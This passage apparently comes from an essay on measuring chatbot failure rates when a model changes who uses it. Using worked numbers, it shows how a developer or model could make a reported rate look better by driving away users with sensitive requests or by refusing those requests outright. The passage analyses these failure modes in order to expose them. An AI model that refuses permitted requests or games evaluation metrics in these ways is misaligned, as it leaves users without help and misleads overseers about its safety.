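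Random assignment still misses new users attracted by a model's reputation, since they hear about the service as a whole. In the companion example, suppose half of the rise in companion share from 1% to 3% comes from existing users and half from new ones. A long experiment on existing users would find a share of about 2% and a failure rate of 0.138%, halfway between the replay's 0.119% and the eventual 0.157%. Bottou and colleagues had a similar problem with advertisers, who are hard to split into separate groups because they bid against one another in the same auctions.

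When nobody can predict the new mix, a developer can forecast the failure rate for a range of possible mixes. If $s$ is the companion share, the example's failure rate is $0.1\% + 1.9\% \times s$. The developer could report that the rate will be between 0.12% and 0.20% if the share ends up between 1% and 5%, and update the forecast as it measures the actual share.

A developer tracking progress over time would report rates on a fixed mix, which deliberately leaves out changes in usage caused by the model. The warmer model's rate on the old mix would stay at 0.119% however many people came to it for company.

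### Lowering the rate by losing users

A developer judged only by its model's live failure rate could lower that rate by making difficult users leave. In the first section's invented comparison, model A fails on 10% of the 2,000 sensitive requests and 0.1% of the 98,000 ordinary ones, for a total of 298 failures in 100,000 requests. If a colder tone drove away the users who send half of the sensitive requests, 198 failures would remain in 99,000 requests. The reported rate would fall from 0.30% to 0.20%, although no reply had improved.

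The people who left might be worse off. If they took their 1,000 requests to a service that fails on 20% of sensitive requests, they would encounter 200 failures instead of 100. Total failures across both services would rise from 298 to 398, while the original developer reported a one-third improvement.

None of this has to be deliberate. A developer might make a model more cautious for good reasons and then, when frustrated users leave, mistake the change in traffic for better behavior. Commercial pressure often works in the other direction. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the internal memo that accompanied the October 2025 warning about GPT-5 set a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily active users 5% by the end of the year. A developer with that goal has a reason to make its model warmer, which could bring in more of the conversations where emotional reliance develops.

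A fixed mix reveals the trick in the example, because model A's rate on the original requests would still be 0.30%. A fixed mix doesn't help if the model drives people away by refusing their requests, because a grader looking for harmful content usually counts a refusal as a success. A model that refused every sensitive request would have no failures on those requests in either mix. Graders therefore need to count needless refusals as a separate kind of failure.

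Developers could also publish the number of requests in each sensitive category and the share of people who return after making one. If either fell sharply, readers would know that a lower failure rate may partly reflect lost users. Such a drop wouldn't prove that those users were harmed, because someone who had been confiding in a chatbot for hours a day might be better off leaving.
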